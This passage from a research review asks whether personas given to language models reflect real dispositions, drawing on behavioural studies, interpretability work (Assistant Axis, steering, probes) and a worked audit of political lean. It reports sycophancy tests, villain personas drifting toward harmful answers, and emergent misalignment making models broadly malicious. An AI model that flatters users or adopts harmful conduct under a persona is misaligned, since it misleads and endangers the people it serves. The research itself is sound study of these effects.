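With a single multiplier, the score on new questions was between 0.62 and 0.79. Separate gains did better in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. OLMo-3 improved most, with its typical error falling from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds, compared with a typical effect of 1.72.

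These predictions were much easier to make because, for every new question, the rule starts from the base model's effect on that same question. The result shows that post-training mostly enlarges or shrinks effects the base model already had. It doesn't show that a persona has a general outlook from which its answers to new questions follow, so it meets the first condition only weakly.

### Borrowed patterns and reworded prompts

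Zhou and colleagues also used the gains from each pair of models to predict the effects in each of the other six pairs, for 42 transfers in total. Even after they adjusted the overall strength of the gains to suit the new pair, the gains predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 transfers, and significantly worse in 29. When they also adjusted the spread of the gains, the predictions were no longer significantly worse than the single multiplier's, but they weren't significantly better either.

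A pattern borrowed from one model can correlate strongly with another model's pattern and still predict it poorly. Suppose post-training multiplies the effects of religion and gender by 1.1 and 0.9 respectively in one model, and by 0.9 and 1.1 in another. The two patterns have a correlation of 0.98 when calculated without subtracting their averages, because all the numbers are close to 1. But using the first model's pattern to predict the second gives about four times the squared error of predicting 1 for both multipliers.

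The changes that post-training made to persona effects failed to transfer between models, but the effects themselves transferred better. Predicting one model's effects directly from another's gave a median Q² of 0.47, so the difference between a cautious person's answers and a risk-taker's, for example, is fairly similar across models. This is expected if the models were trained on similar text. But if post-training enlarged the effect of religion in one model, that is weak evidence that it did so in another.

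Gains fitted to the original prompt also worked less well when the prompt was reworded. The original addressed the model as "you", while the new version described "the respondent" in the third person and asked for the respondent's choice. Gains fitted to the new wording did better than the old ones in all six pairs tested, and in three pairs the old ones did worse than a single multiplier. Part of this drop may come from the change of task, as with the prompt that asked what Earl would say. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old gains were still useful in four of the six pairs.

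More worryingly for persona probes, Zhou and colleagues found that changing a single trait in a full biography had only 2% to 10% as much effect on the base models as changing it in a one-line persona. A shift produced by "You accept moderate risk" might therefore almost disappear once the persona also includes a job, a family and a history.

### Saying "I am Voldemort" and acting like him

A-or-B questions still only test a model's answers. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how deeply a model adopts a persona and whether its behaviour changes too. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and, as a harmless control, Curie. They ran each version of a persona through 30 tests, which GPT-4.1 scored.

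Their first measure, persona-adoption depth, is high if the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so when the user tells it to step out of the role. The second, value drift, is high if the model behaves worse on prompts that involve values, such as a request for chemicals that make a dangerous gas. Both run from 0 to 1. These are the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort:

| Source of the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
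|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with a tag that switches the persona on | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Full system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for someone writing personas. The full system prompt also included instructions to speak in Voldemort's voice and answer everything in character. Prompts with such an instruction produced a value drift of 0.56 to 0.66. The name alone produced only 0.18, although the model still firmly identified as Voldemort. A persona such as "You are a retired wheat farmer" resembles the name-only prompt. If it changes opinions but not behaviour, the reason may be that the prompt has no instruction to act in character, so a study of behaviour should also try adding "Answer every question as he would".

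However, value drift would detect little in a farmer persona, because it counts almost only changes towards harm. The Curie persona reached deep adoption with almost no drift, but its priorities could have been quite different from the default's without changing the score. A persona probe needs a measure such as the town budget, on which ordinary people differ without being dangerous.

Berczi and colleagues were surprised that a two-sentence prompt changed the model at least as deeply as fine-tuning did. A commenter on the post was "quite skeptical", citing earlier research in which prompting and fine-tuning differed greatly on adversarial prompts, and wondered whether large models are just better at following system prompts. This suspicion is reasonable, because a model instructed to answer everything in character may only be obeying the system prompt when it stays in character after a user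 asks it to stop.

The finding held up when Claude Haiku 4.5 rescored the answers. But the comparison covers one model, two personas and a narrow kind of fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning produced more drift on a few tests. With the Voldemort system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a depth of only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. The depth score also doesn't capture that a prompted persona disappears when the researcher deletes the prompt, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the model itself.

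### Stated traits and conduct

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared how personas affected models' questionnaire answers with how they affected behaviour. They gave 12 post-trained models either an agreeable persona or a self-disciplined one. They tested the agreeable persona for sycophancy by checking whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing that the user disagreed. They tested the self-disciplined persona with a card game in which turning over more cards brings more reward and more risk.

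The analysis used the scores to predict whether the model had been given the persona. The ranges in the table cover three ways of writing each persona.

| Persona | Score used for the prediction | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-disciplined | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-disciplined | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

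A coefficient of 3.6 means that when self-reported agreeableness is one standard deviation higher, the odds that the model had the persona are about 37 times higher. For sycophancy, the odds are at most 1.4 times higher. The coefficients show how well each score predicts whether the model had the persona, not how far the persona moved the score. For small effects, however, the coefficient is close to the shift in standard deviations, so 0.32 corresponds to a shift of roughly a third of a standard deviation.

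A real agreeable person might not have shifted much further. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlations between people's broad traits and particular behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. At 0.20, someone two standard deviations more agreeable than average would be only 0.4 standard deviations more sycophantic. The largest effect in the earlier experiment is close to that, and the others are smaller.

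In their follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to turn cards over carefully in this game. The correlation between stated intentions and sycophantic behaviour was 0.47 when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, but −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. For honesty, which they measured through the models' confidence in their own answers, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Researchers who put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation can therefore mistake the influence of earlier answers for a disposition.

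When the separate conversations were repeated with 30 personas, stated intentions became more consistent from one conversation to another in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But the correlation for sycophancy rose only to 0.09, and for honesty it fell to 0.38. Nine models had shown no reliable link between intentions and behaviour across conversations, and the personas didn't create one in any of them.

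Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in behaviour in *ActTraitBench*, which used newer models and 11 scenarios in which people's choices correlate with their personality scores. They gave 14 models personas meant to score 4 (high) or 2 (low) on a trait, on a scale from 1 to 5, and measured how far the models' scores were from these targets. Claude Sonnet 4.6's self-reports were off by 0.31 on average, and its behaviour by 0.54. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 0.12 and 0.55. In 12 of the 14 models, behaviour was further from the targets than self-reports were.

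The personas moved every model's behaviour towards the targets, typically about half of the way. If a model's behaviour scored D under both personas, it would miss the two targets by |4 − D| and |2 − D|, which average at least 1. The actual averages ranged from 0.32 to 0.92.

Real people would miss these targets too. In the human sample, the correlations between self-reports and behaviour in the scenarios ranged from 0.21 to 0.54. If both measures average 3 and have the same spread, someone with a self-report of 4 should score between 3.2 and 3.5 on behaviour, missing the target by 0.5 to 0.8. Many of the models missed by 0.8 or less. However, the AI judge scored each numerical choice together with a written explanation, so a convincing explanation could have raised a persona's behaviour score.

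### Actions that the persona doesn't name

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, directly tested the third condition. They built three investigation games with the same structure and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. The games differed only in their story, which was about a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft in a mansion. Three models played the games under ten personas, such as a methodical reader and a quick, intuitive thinker.

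The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the mansion. Within a single game, however, the persona could make a large difference. In one case, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. A shift in behaviour on one task is therefore not enough to show a disposition.

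The personas that behaved most consistently across stories were mostly those whose descriptions named an action. One that "prefers learning through conversation" consistently talked more than the others, while one given to high-level thinking had no stable pattern. Wang and colleagues rewrote a consistent persona to remove the words that pointed to an action but keep its psychological content, and its consistency across stories fell by 95%. Its consistency had therefore come largely from an instruction about what to do.

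Results from writing tasks are more favourable, although writing is closer to talk than to conduct. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, compared survey answers, essays, social media posts and chats by five models. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is none, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.07 for happy and sad personas, 0.23 for occupations and 0.40 for political personas. But some questions were about music or free time, and neutral answers counted as inconsistent, even though a conservative farmer's taste in music need not reflect his politics.

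Reusens and colleagues also found that models had trouble remaining antagonistic or careless, possibly because the Assistant's usual manner carries over into the personas. A pleasant persona may therefore seem more deeply adopted than an unpleasant one only because it is closer to the default.

### Personas that lowered test scores

A persona can also change how well a model reasons. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) gave four models 24 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine, under 19 personas. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as "a physically-disabled person" than as "an able-bodied person". In 58% of its errors under the disabled persona, the model declined to answer, sometimes on the grounds that a physically disabled person couldn't do the mathematics. Yet when asked directly, it rejected the idea that disability affects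 mathematical ability.

This is one of the clearest cases in which a persona reveals an assumption that contradicts the model's default answers. The prompts contributed, since one version told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". But no prompt included the claim that disabled people are bad at mathematics, so that assumption came from the model. In ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas did worse on at least one set of questions, compared with 42% in GPT-4-Turbo, the least affected model.

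Later studies mostly report much smaller effects. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on difficult science questions varied by only 2.2% across gender personas. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), the persona of a student described in negative terms lowered the average probability of the correct answer by just 0.0027.

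Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found large drops in scores in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, but they altered neurons associated with personality traits instead of writing prompts. All ten settings lowered scores on one set of reasoning tasks, including opposites such as high and low extraversion. That looks more like damage from the intervention than an effect of personality. The effects on reasoning were largest in a model with 7 billion parameters and much smaller in one with 14 billion.

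The most recent study, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), described the developer whom the model was helping, using 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience. Correctness fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro but rose by 3.4% to 5.7% in GPT-OSS-120B. Since every description helped GPT-OSS-120B, the presence of a description probably mattered more than its content. None of these studies repeats the 2024 experiment on current models, but together they suggest that the large drops mainly affected older models.

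### A real disposition or a thorough imitation

Suppose the farmer meets all three conditions: his new answers are predictable, rewording doesn't change them, and his town budget gives more to churches. The persona may have drawn on a disposition the model already had. Or the model may know a great deal about farmers and imitate one thoroughly, even when writing a budget.

More tests of the farmer won't settle this, because a perfect imitation would pass them all, but looking at what the behaviour depends on can help. Voldemort's values mostly didn't affect GPT-4.1's behaviour until the prompt told it to answer in character, and the consistent personas in the investigation games depended on wording that named an action. Both results favour imitation, since a disposition of the model's own shouldn't need such precise instructions.

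The tendency that looks most like a disposition in these experiments appeared without any persona. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' behaviour on a test of implicit bias, which involved matching social groups with good or bad words, correlated at 0.98 between one conversation and another. But the prompts may have contained nothing relevant enough to change this behaviour, which could also explain why basic beliefs stayed fixed under different identities.

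ChatGPT-3.5 was imitating when it took on the disabled persona, but its imitation relied on an assumption about disabled people that it already had. A persona can therefore be only a performance and still reveal what the model assumes about a group, though not how the model treats anyone by default.

If the persona selection model is right, the Assistant is also a character, so the distinction between real and imitated dispositions is less sharp. In practice, the Assistant still differs from an assigned persona because its tendencies appear without being requested. Evidence from inside the model may help show whether a persona replaces those tendencies or only hides them.

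### Giving the default the same tests

A deep farmer persona shows that the model can sustain a farmer's outlook, but its default answers may still not reflect an outlook of any depth. In a hypothetical example, the model rates its support for church charity and then divides a town's welfare budget.

| | Support for church charity (1–10) | Share of budget for church charities |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | 10% |
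| Farmer | 8 | 10% |

Neither the farmer's stated support nor the default's lack of support affected the budget, so the empty position could be the farmer's, the default's or both. Budgets drawn up by real people with similar ratings would help to show which. If the farmer had given 30%, his persona would look deeper, but the researcher still wouldn't know whether the default's 10% had anything to do with its rating of 3.

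How a model describes itself by default is often a poor guide to how it behaves. When Yang and colleagues tested models without a persona, GLM-5 rated its own neuroticism at 1.08 out of 5, but its behaviour scored 3.39. MiniMax M2.5 rated its agreeableness at 4.58, but its behaviour scored 2.51. The gap between self-reports and behaviour was larger than in the human sample for 11 of the 14 models.

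Self-reports may not match behaviour even when the questionnaire is designed for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used traits derived from models' behaviour, but self-reports still barely correlated with people's ratings of the models' conduct. On a trait close to helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Using only an AI judge to check what a model says in its default voice could therefore make those statements look far more trustworthy than they are.

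*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly in 25 models, even though it built the scenarios from the questionnaire's own statements. Some mismatches may be sensible, since a model can favour considering other people's views in general but advise against it when the other person's view is harmful. A researcher should therefore compare the default's behaviour across several situations before deciding that its stated view has no bearing on what it does.

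*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for stable traits in what models do over many runs, rather than in what they report about themselves. To test the poverty question this way, a researcher could have the default voice divide budgets, rank grant applications and summarise news stories about poor families, each in a new conversation, and then give the farmer persona the same tasks. If the default voice treats poverty as a technical problem in all of these tasks, it has a stable tendency that a questionnaire can't establish. If it does so only when asked for its opinion, the persona shift on that question is a difference in how the two voices talk.

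## Looking inside the model for the default and its personas

A model's answers can't show whether a persona replaces the Assistant's tendencies or only hides them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can record its internal activity while it answers. The developers of Claude and GPT keep the weights of their best models private, so these recordings come from open models, many of them small.

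### Activations, directions and components

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so it marks a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

A direction in that space is another list of 4,096 numbers. To find a direction for French, a researcher could average the activations for French texts and subtract the average for English ones. If x is the activations for a new text and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

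x · v = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

gives the text's position along the direction. The researcher can also add a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing, a technique known as steering. If the model then switches to French, the direction affects what the model does and isn't just a by-product of reading French.

Principal component analysis finds directions without using labels. The first component is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In this invented example, a model has only two activations.

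| Role | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 1 | 4 |
| Poet | 1 | 6 |
| Tutor | 9 | 4 |
| Reviewer | 9 | 6 |
| Default | 9 | 5 |

The four roles differ far more on the first activation than on the second, so the first component runs along that activation and accounts for 94% of the variance among the roles. The default is at one end of the first component and in the middle of the second. The components have no labels, so a researcher has to compare the roles at each end to work out what separates them.

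### Where the default sits among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues found much the same arrangement in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, or 1,200 answers per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"

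An AI judge then labeled each answer as fully in character, partly in character (the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role), or ignoring the role. The researchers discarded the answers that ignored the role. They averaged the activations at a layer halfway through the model, over all the tokens in the remaining answers, to get a vector for the role. Many roles got two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play.

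The default vector came from asking the same 240 questions five times, once with no system prompt and once with each of four prompts such as "Respond as yourself". So four fifths of the "default" answers came from a model that had been told what to be, which isn't quite the empty-prompt condition a persona probe should use.

The first component had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default was near the reviewers and consultants, 3% of the way in from the edge. On each of the next nine components, it was between 27% and 50% of the way in, where 50% is the middle. The roles most similar to the default included generalist, interpreter and synthesizer, while fool, zealot and narcissist were among the least similar in two of the three models.

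Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the default vector minus the average of the vectors for full role-play. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

These results support treating the default as one more character that a researcher can locate among the others. The first component was also nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92. The number of components needed to describe the roles varied much more. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

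However, how prominent the axis is depends on the roles. Including partial role-play probably made it more prominent, because those answers differ from the rest in how much of the Assistant they keep. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a different set of personas, including a frustrated one and others defined by a culture or by writing in capitals, and found that the first component tracked how tightly the persona constrained the model's behaviour. A study of worldviews would need a space built from personas such as farmers, priests and activists, which might have yet another main component.

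### What the base model already contains

To find out whether post-training creates this space, Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma 2 27B's answers through its base model. The components were nearly identical to those from the post-trained model. The base model therefore distinguishes a pirate's prose from a consultant's when it reads them, as expected of a model trained on a vast range of writing, but this doesn't show that it would play either role in the same way.

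Steering gives better evidence. The researchers took the Assistant Axis from post-trained models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while these base models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about being a therapist or consultant. In both models, it also significantly reduced the number of completions about a spiritual or religious purpose.

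That last result is the closest the study comes to a finding about worldview. The default answer about poverty left out God and the church, possibly because the character behind it derives from secular professionals in the training text. But the study's sentences described the speaker's own job, and a consultant can be devout without mentioning it when she describes her work.

### What the axis leaves out

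A character's position on the Assistant Axis measures how much it resembles the Assistant, and reflects very little of what it believes. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant. Two economists with opposite views on welfare could easily be at the same point, because the axis separates characters like consultants from characters like ghosts, and both economists are much more like consultants.

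The persona components also explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations when Lu and colleagues measured 18,777 replies from real chats. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies. A difference in worldview could appear in either the explained or the unexplained variance, since a model's assumptions about poverty may show only when poverty is the topic.

The default also moves along the axis. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position. Questionnaire items about suffering or the purpose of the universe may therefore move a model away from its usual default.

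### How political personas rearrange concepts

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, looked for beliefs more directly. They gave eight open models the prompts "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For the default, they used both an empty prompt and "Respond as a helpful AI assistant". They recorded each model's activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes from pairs of opposites, such as good/bad and collective/individual.

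If a persona has its own outlook, its liberal–conservative and good–bad axes should be related differently from the default's. To test this in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured each word's position on both axes and correlated the two positions.

| Prompt | Correlation between "liberal" and "good" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Helpful AI assistant | 0.21 |
| Liberal Democrat | 0.75 |
| Conservative Republican | −0.79 |

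The personas also differed on matters less obvious than party loyalty. "Collective" lined up with "strong" and "good" under the liberal persona but was almost unrelated to them under the conservative one, where "hard" lined up with "good" instead. A single sentence in the system prompt can therefore change how the model relates concepts as well as which words it uses.

It is less clear whose outlook the personas have. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the differences between the two personas with the differences between simple word models trained on liberal and on conservative text. The correlation averaged 0.64 across the eight models. But the text came from partisan news, podcasts and campaign emails, whose writers are more partisan than most voters. One would expect this match if personas exaggerate the gap between the parties, as they often do in surveys.

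With no prompt, the model associated "liberal" with neither good nor bad, yet its default answers tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. A researcher who asked it only about liberals in general might find no lean and miss the one in its answers on particular issues. The "helpful assistant" prompt also produced a slight lean where the empty prompt produced none, which is another reason to report results for both.

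### One preference signal for many personas

The Assistant prefers some tasks to others, and an assigned persona may prefer different ones. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Oscar Gilg and colleagues, examines whether the model represents both sets of preferences in the same way.

They had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and converted the choices into a score for each task. Then they trained a linear probe, which finds the direction in the model's activations that best predicts these scores. On tasks left out of its training, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the model's preferences.

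The probe was trained only on the default condition, so it might have learned only the Assistant's preferences. An "evil" persona can test this because its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146). A probe that could only reproduce the Assistant's preferences should show about the same negative correlation with the evil persona's. Instead, the probe's predictions from activations under that persona correlated positively with its preferences (+0.243), though this correlation is weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

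Another test compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions of them. The probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower in the default condition and 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text scored the harmful tasks lower in both conditions, so the wording of the prompt and tasks doesn't easily explain the reversal.

Steering shows that the signal affects choices. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at no more than 6% of the activations' typical size. Across six personas, the probability of choosing the boosted task went from about 0.05 at one extreme of steering to 0.95 at the other. In open-ended writing, the same steering appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian.

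Steering could make the model choose tasks that went against its persona prompt, which shouldn't happen if the signal represented only obedience to that prompt and nothing like a preference.

A prompted persona thus seems to use some of the same machinery as the default but mark different things as desirable. That counts against the idea that the model keeps choosing as the Assistant and merely phrases its choices in character. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences that stayed the same beneath every persona, as one might expect if a single agent were playing them all, but found no clear sign of such a set. Linear probes on two models could easily miss such an agent, so this is only mild evidence against its existence.

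The sharing has limits. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, steering had no comparable effect, and probes hardly transferred between the model's default and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Smaller models may reuse one signal because they have less room for several. If so, the result might not hold for the models most people use.

### Whether the model's picture of the truth changes

A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model's internal representation of such a claim also shifts towards true. They trained probes to separate true from false statements, then applied the probes to Llama 3.3 70B as it played 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie.

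Each persona had 120 statements that people of its time believed, such as one about the "luminiferous aether" that was supposed to carry light, and 120 on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. All 240 statements are false, so a difference between the two sets should come from the persona.

With a system prompt, Llama identified as the character in every test. The believed falsehoods scored higher on truth than the other falsehoods for all 15 personas, as expected. But the gap was small, and it arose mainly because the believed falsehoods' truth scores fell less. The model answered as Darwin would have but, as far as the probe could tell, still represented the aether as false.

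Training a character into the model could have more effect. On the table's scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The last column shows how often the model stood by a false claim when told that many experts disagree.

| How Llama acquired the character | Movement towards "true" | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
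| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Open Character Training trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it further on the character's descriptions of itself. In emergent misalignment, described earlier, narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model broadly malicious. Its figure of 0.28 isn't strictly comparable with the others because its row uses different statements, and this figure comes from ones that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

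The middle row may matter most for the default voice. Developers also shape the Assistant with written principles, and it gets far more training than a persona assigned in one sentence. If this kind of training can change what a model represents as true, the default's assumptions may be more firmly represented as true than those of a prompted farmer persona. Sturgeon's team found the internal shift mainly in the larger of two models, so this inference needs more tests.

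Two other studies found that role-play without any training can change the truth signal considerably. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model gradually came to describe itself as a god with knowledge of chakras, centres of spiritual energy in some Indian traditions. Afterwards, the model's representation of basic science facts was mostly intact, but its representations of true and false answers to questions about the conversation's topic had swapped.

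When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in belief, which seems right, since people don't usually change their beliefs with every turn of a debate. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have played a part.

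Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar split with their political personas. Their truth probes, trained with no persona, still classified ordinary facts correctly, though one probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. For disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse, the median probability of "true" was well above 50% by default and well below 50% under the conservative persona.

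The subject matter may explain much of the disagreement. The aether is a settled question, and a model's training data includes many texts that treat it as one. Some groups assert claims about voter fraud or chakras and others deny them, so the model has an alternative view to switch to. Claims about the causes of poverty are more like these disputed claims, so a farmer persona may well shift the truth signal on them.

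The studies also read the signal at different points in the text. Kozlowski and colleagues read it at the last token before the reply, where a persona's effects are largest, and Lampinen's team read it at the word "yes" or "no" in the answer. At either point, a truth probe may partly detect which answer the role calls for. Sturgeon's team read it at the end of the statement, in the user's message, but reports similar results when the statement is in the model's own turn. Testing the same settled and disputed claims on one model at all of these points would show how much of the apparent change of belief is preparation to speak in character.

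### Whether the Assistant colours every other persona

Some researchers think the Assistant is a privileged character that the model treats differently from all the others and may carry into them. Post-training adjusts the model mainly on the Assistant's lines, and partly rewards it for good results instead of likely text. With enough post-training, the Assistant might become part of how the model writes everything, rather than one role among many. In the coin toss reported by Marks and colleagues, the user's line favoured the outcome the Assistant would want, which fits this view. Asvin G (2026) argues for it in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, using tests of how well models recognise their own writing across personas, with the Assistant as the reference point.

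The most detailed internal evidence comes from *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026), which studied Gemma-3-4B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into a few features from a dictionary of about 65,000. The model replied to emotional messages as the Assistant and as four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories about characters with strong emotions.

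Danilov and colleagues steered with each feature that passed their filters. Fifteen of the features made other characters more like the Assistant, for instance by making them offer help, comfort the user or mention being an AI. The features for the Assistant's behavioural traits were active in 82% of the Assistant's replies on average and 57% of the personas' replies, but in no more than 2.2% of the stories. A feature for validating the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from every persona, including the dog. The researchers conclude that a persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds a style and an "immersive" mode. They confirmed the main findings on Llama-3.1-8B.

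The best objection is that the personas and the Assistant were doing the same job, answering an upset user in a chat, whereas the stories had no user to comfort. A feature for validating feelings might be active whenever any character replies kindly to a distressed person, and an English teacher would do that without any influence from the Assistant. A cruel or indifferent persona would have been a better test, but all four were harmless. The objection is weaker for the feature linked to being an artificial system, because playing a janitor doesn't call for it. That feature was active in 47% to 99% of replies, depending on the persona.

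Finding that personas share internal machinery also doesn't show that the Assistant has a special status among them. Gilg and colleagues trained a separate preference probe on each of seven personas, and every probe transferred to every other persona better than the similarity of their preferences would predict. Some sharing is inevitable because the same network produces every persona. To show that the Assistant is special, a study would have to find that the Assistant's traits carry over to other personas more than those personas' traits carry over to the Assistant or to one another.

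Even then, a persona could share the Assistant's comforting tone while holding a farmer's opinions, and none of the fifteen features is about why people are poor. Steering could test whether the default's opinions leak into the persona as well. If they do, steering the farmer persona away from the Assistant along the axis should lower λ, the default's share in its answers. Its survey answers should move towards those of real farmers, especially on questions where the default and real farmers differ widely. Steering by the same amount in a random direction should not have that effect. The steering would have to be small, because Llama's and Gemma's writing became mystical and theatrical when Lu and colleagues steered them too far.

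## A worked audit with numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know what a model assumes about poverty by default, and whether its answers are closer to those of left-wing or right-wing Americans. The numbers in this audit are invented and small enough to check by hand.

The model rates four statements from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree"). The auditor asks for every rating in a new conversation, 20 times with an empty system prompt and 20 times under each of two personas. The persona prompts are identical except that one says "You describe yourself as liberal" and the other "You describe yourself as conservative". These are the average ratings:

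| Statement | Default | Left persona | Right persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The government should spend more on the poor. | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2. Most poor people just need to work harder. | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Low wages are a main cause of poverty. | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Good research could settle most arguments about poverty. | 2 | 1 | 1 |

### The position index

Each column is a point in a space with four dimensions, one per statement. Call the points D (default), L (left persona) and R (right persona). The auditor draws a straight line from L to R and finds the place on it that is nearest to D. The position index gives that place as a fraction of the way from L to R:

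position = (D − L) · (R − L) / |R − L|²

For these ratings,

D − L = (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1)

R − L = (−2, 2, −2, 0)

position = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / (4 + 4 + 4 + 0) = 3/12 = 0.25

An index of 0 means the default has the same position as the left persona, and an index of 1 means it has the same position as the right persona. Here, the default is a quarter of the way from the left persona to the right one. The index can fall below 0 if the default is further left than the left persona, or rise above 1 if it is further right than the right persona.

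Unlike the correlations in the 2023 ChatGPT study, the index depends on how far apart the answers are. It averages the default's position on each statement, weighted by the square of the gap between the personas. A statement that separates the personas by two points therefore counts four times as much as one that separates them by one point, and statement 4, where the personas agree, doesn't count at all. If the personas barely differ on any statement, the denominator is close to zero, and small changes in the answers can change the index a lot.

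### The remainder

The nearest place on the line is (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 1). Subtracting it from the default's ratings leaves a remainder:

D − L − 0.25 (R − L) = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The whole remainder comes from statement 4. The default agrees that research could settle most arguments about poverty, while both personas disagree, so no position between left and right describes the default's answer. The same assumption appeared in the earlier example, where the default answer left the causes of poverty to researchers.

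The remainder is at right angles to the line, so the squared distances add. The squared distance from the left persona to the default is 1.75, of which 0.75 is along the line and 1 is off it. An auditor who published only the 0.25 would leave out 57% of the squared distance.

A remainder can also reveal strong answers that cancel out in the average, a problem *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises. Suppose another model's default is (3, 1.5, 3, 1). Its index is also 0.25, but it gives exactly the left persona's answers to three statements and close to the right persona's answer on whether poor people just need to work harder. Its remainder is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), so the auditor can tell the two models apart.

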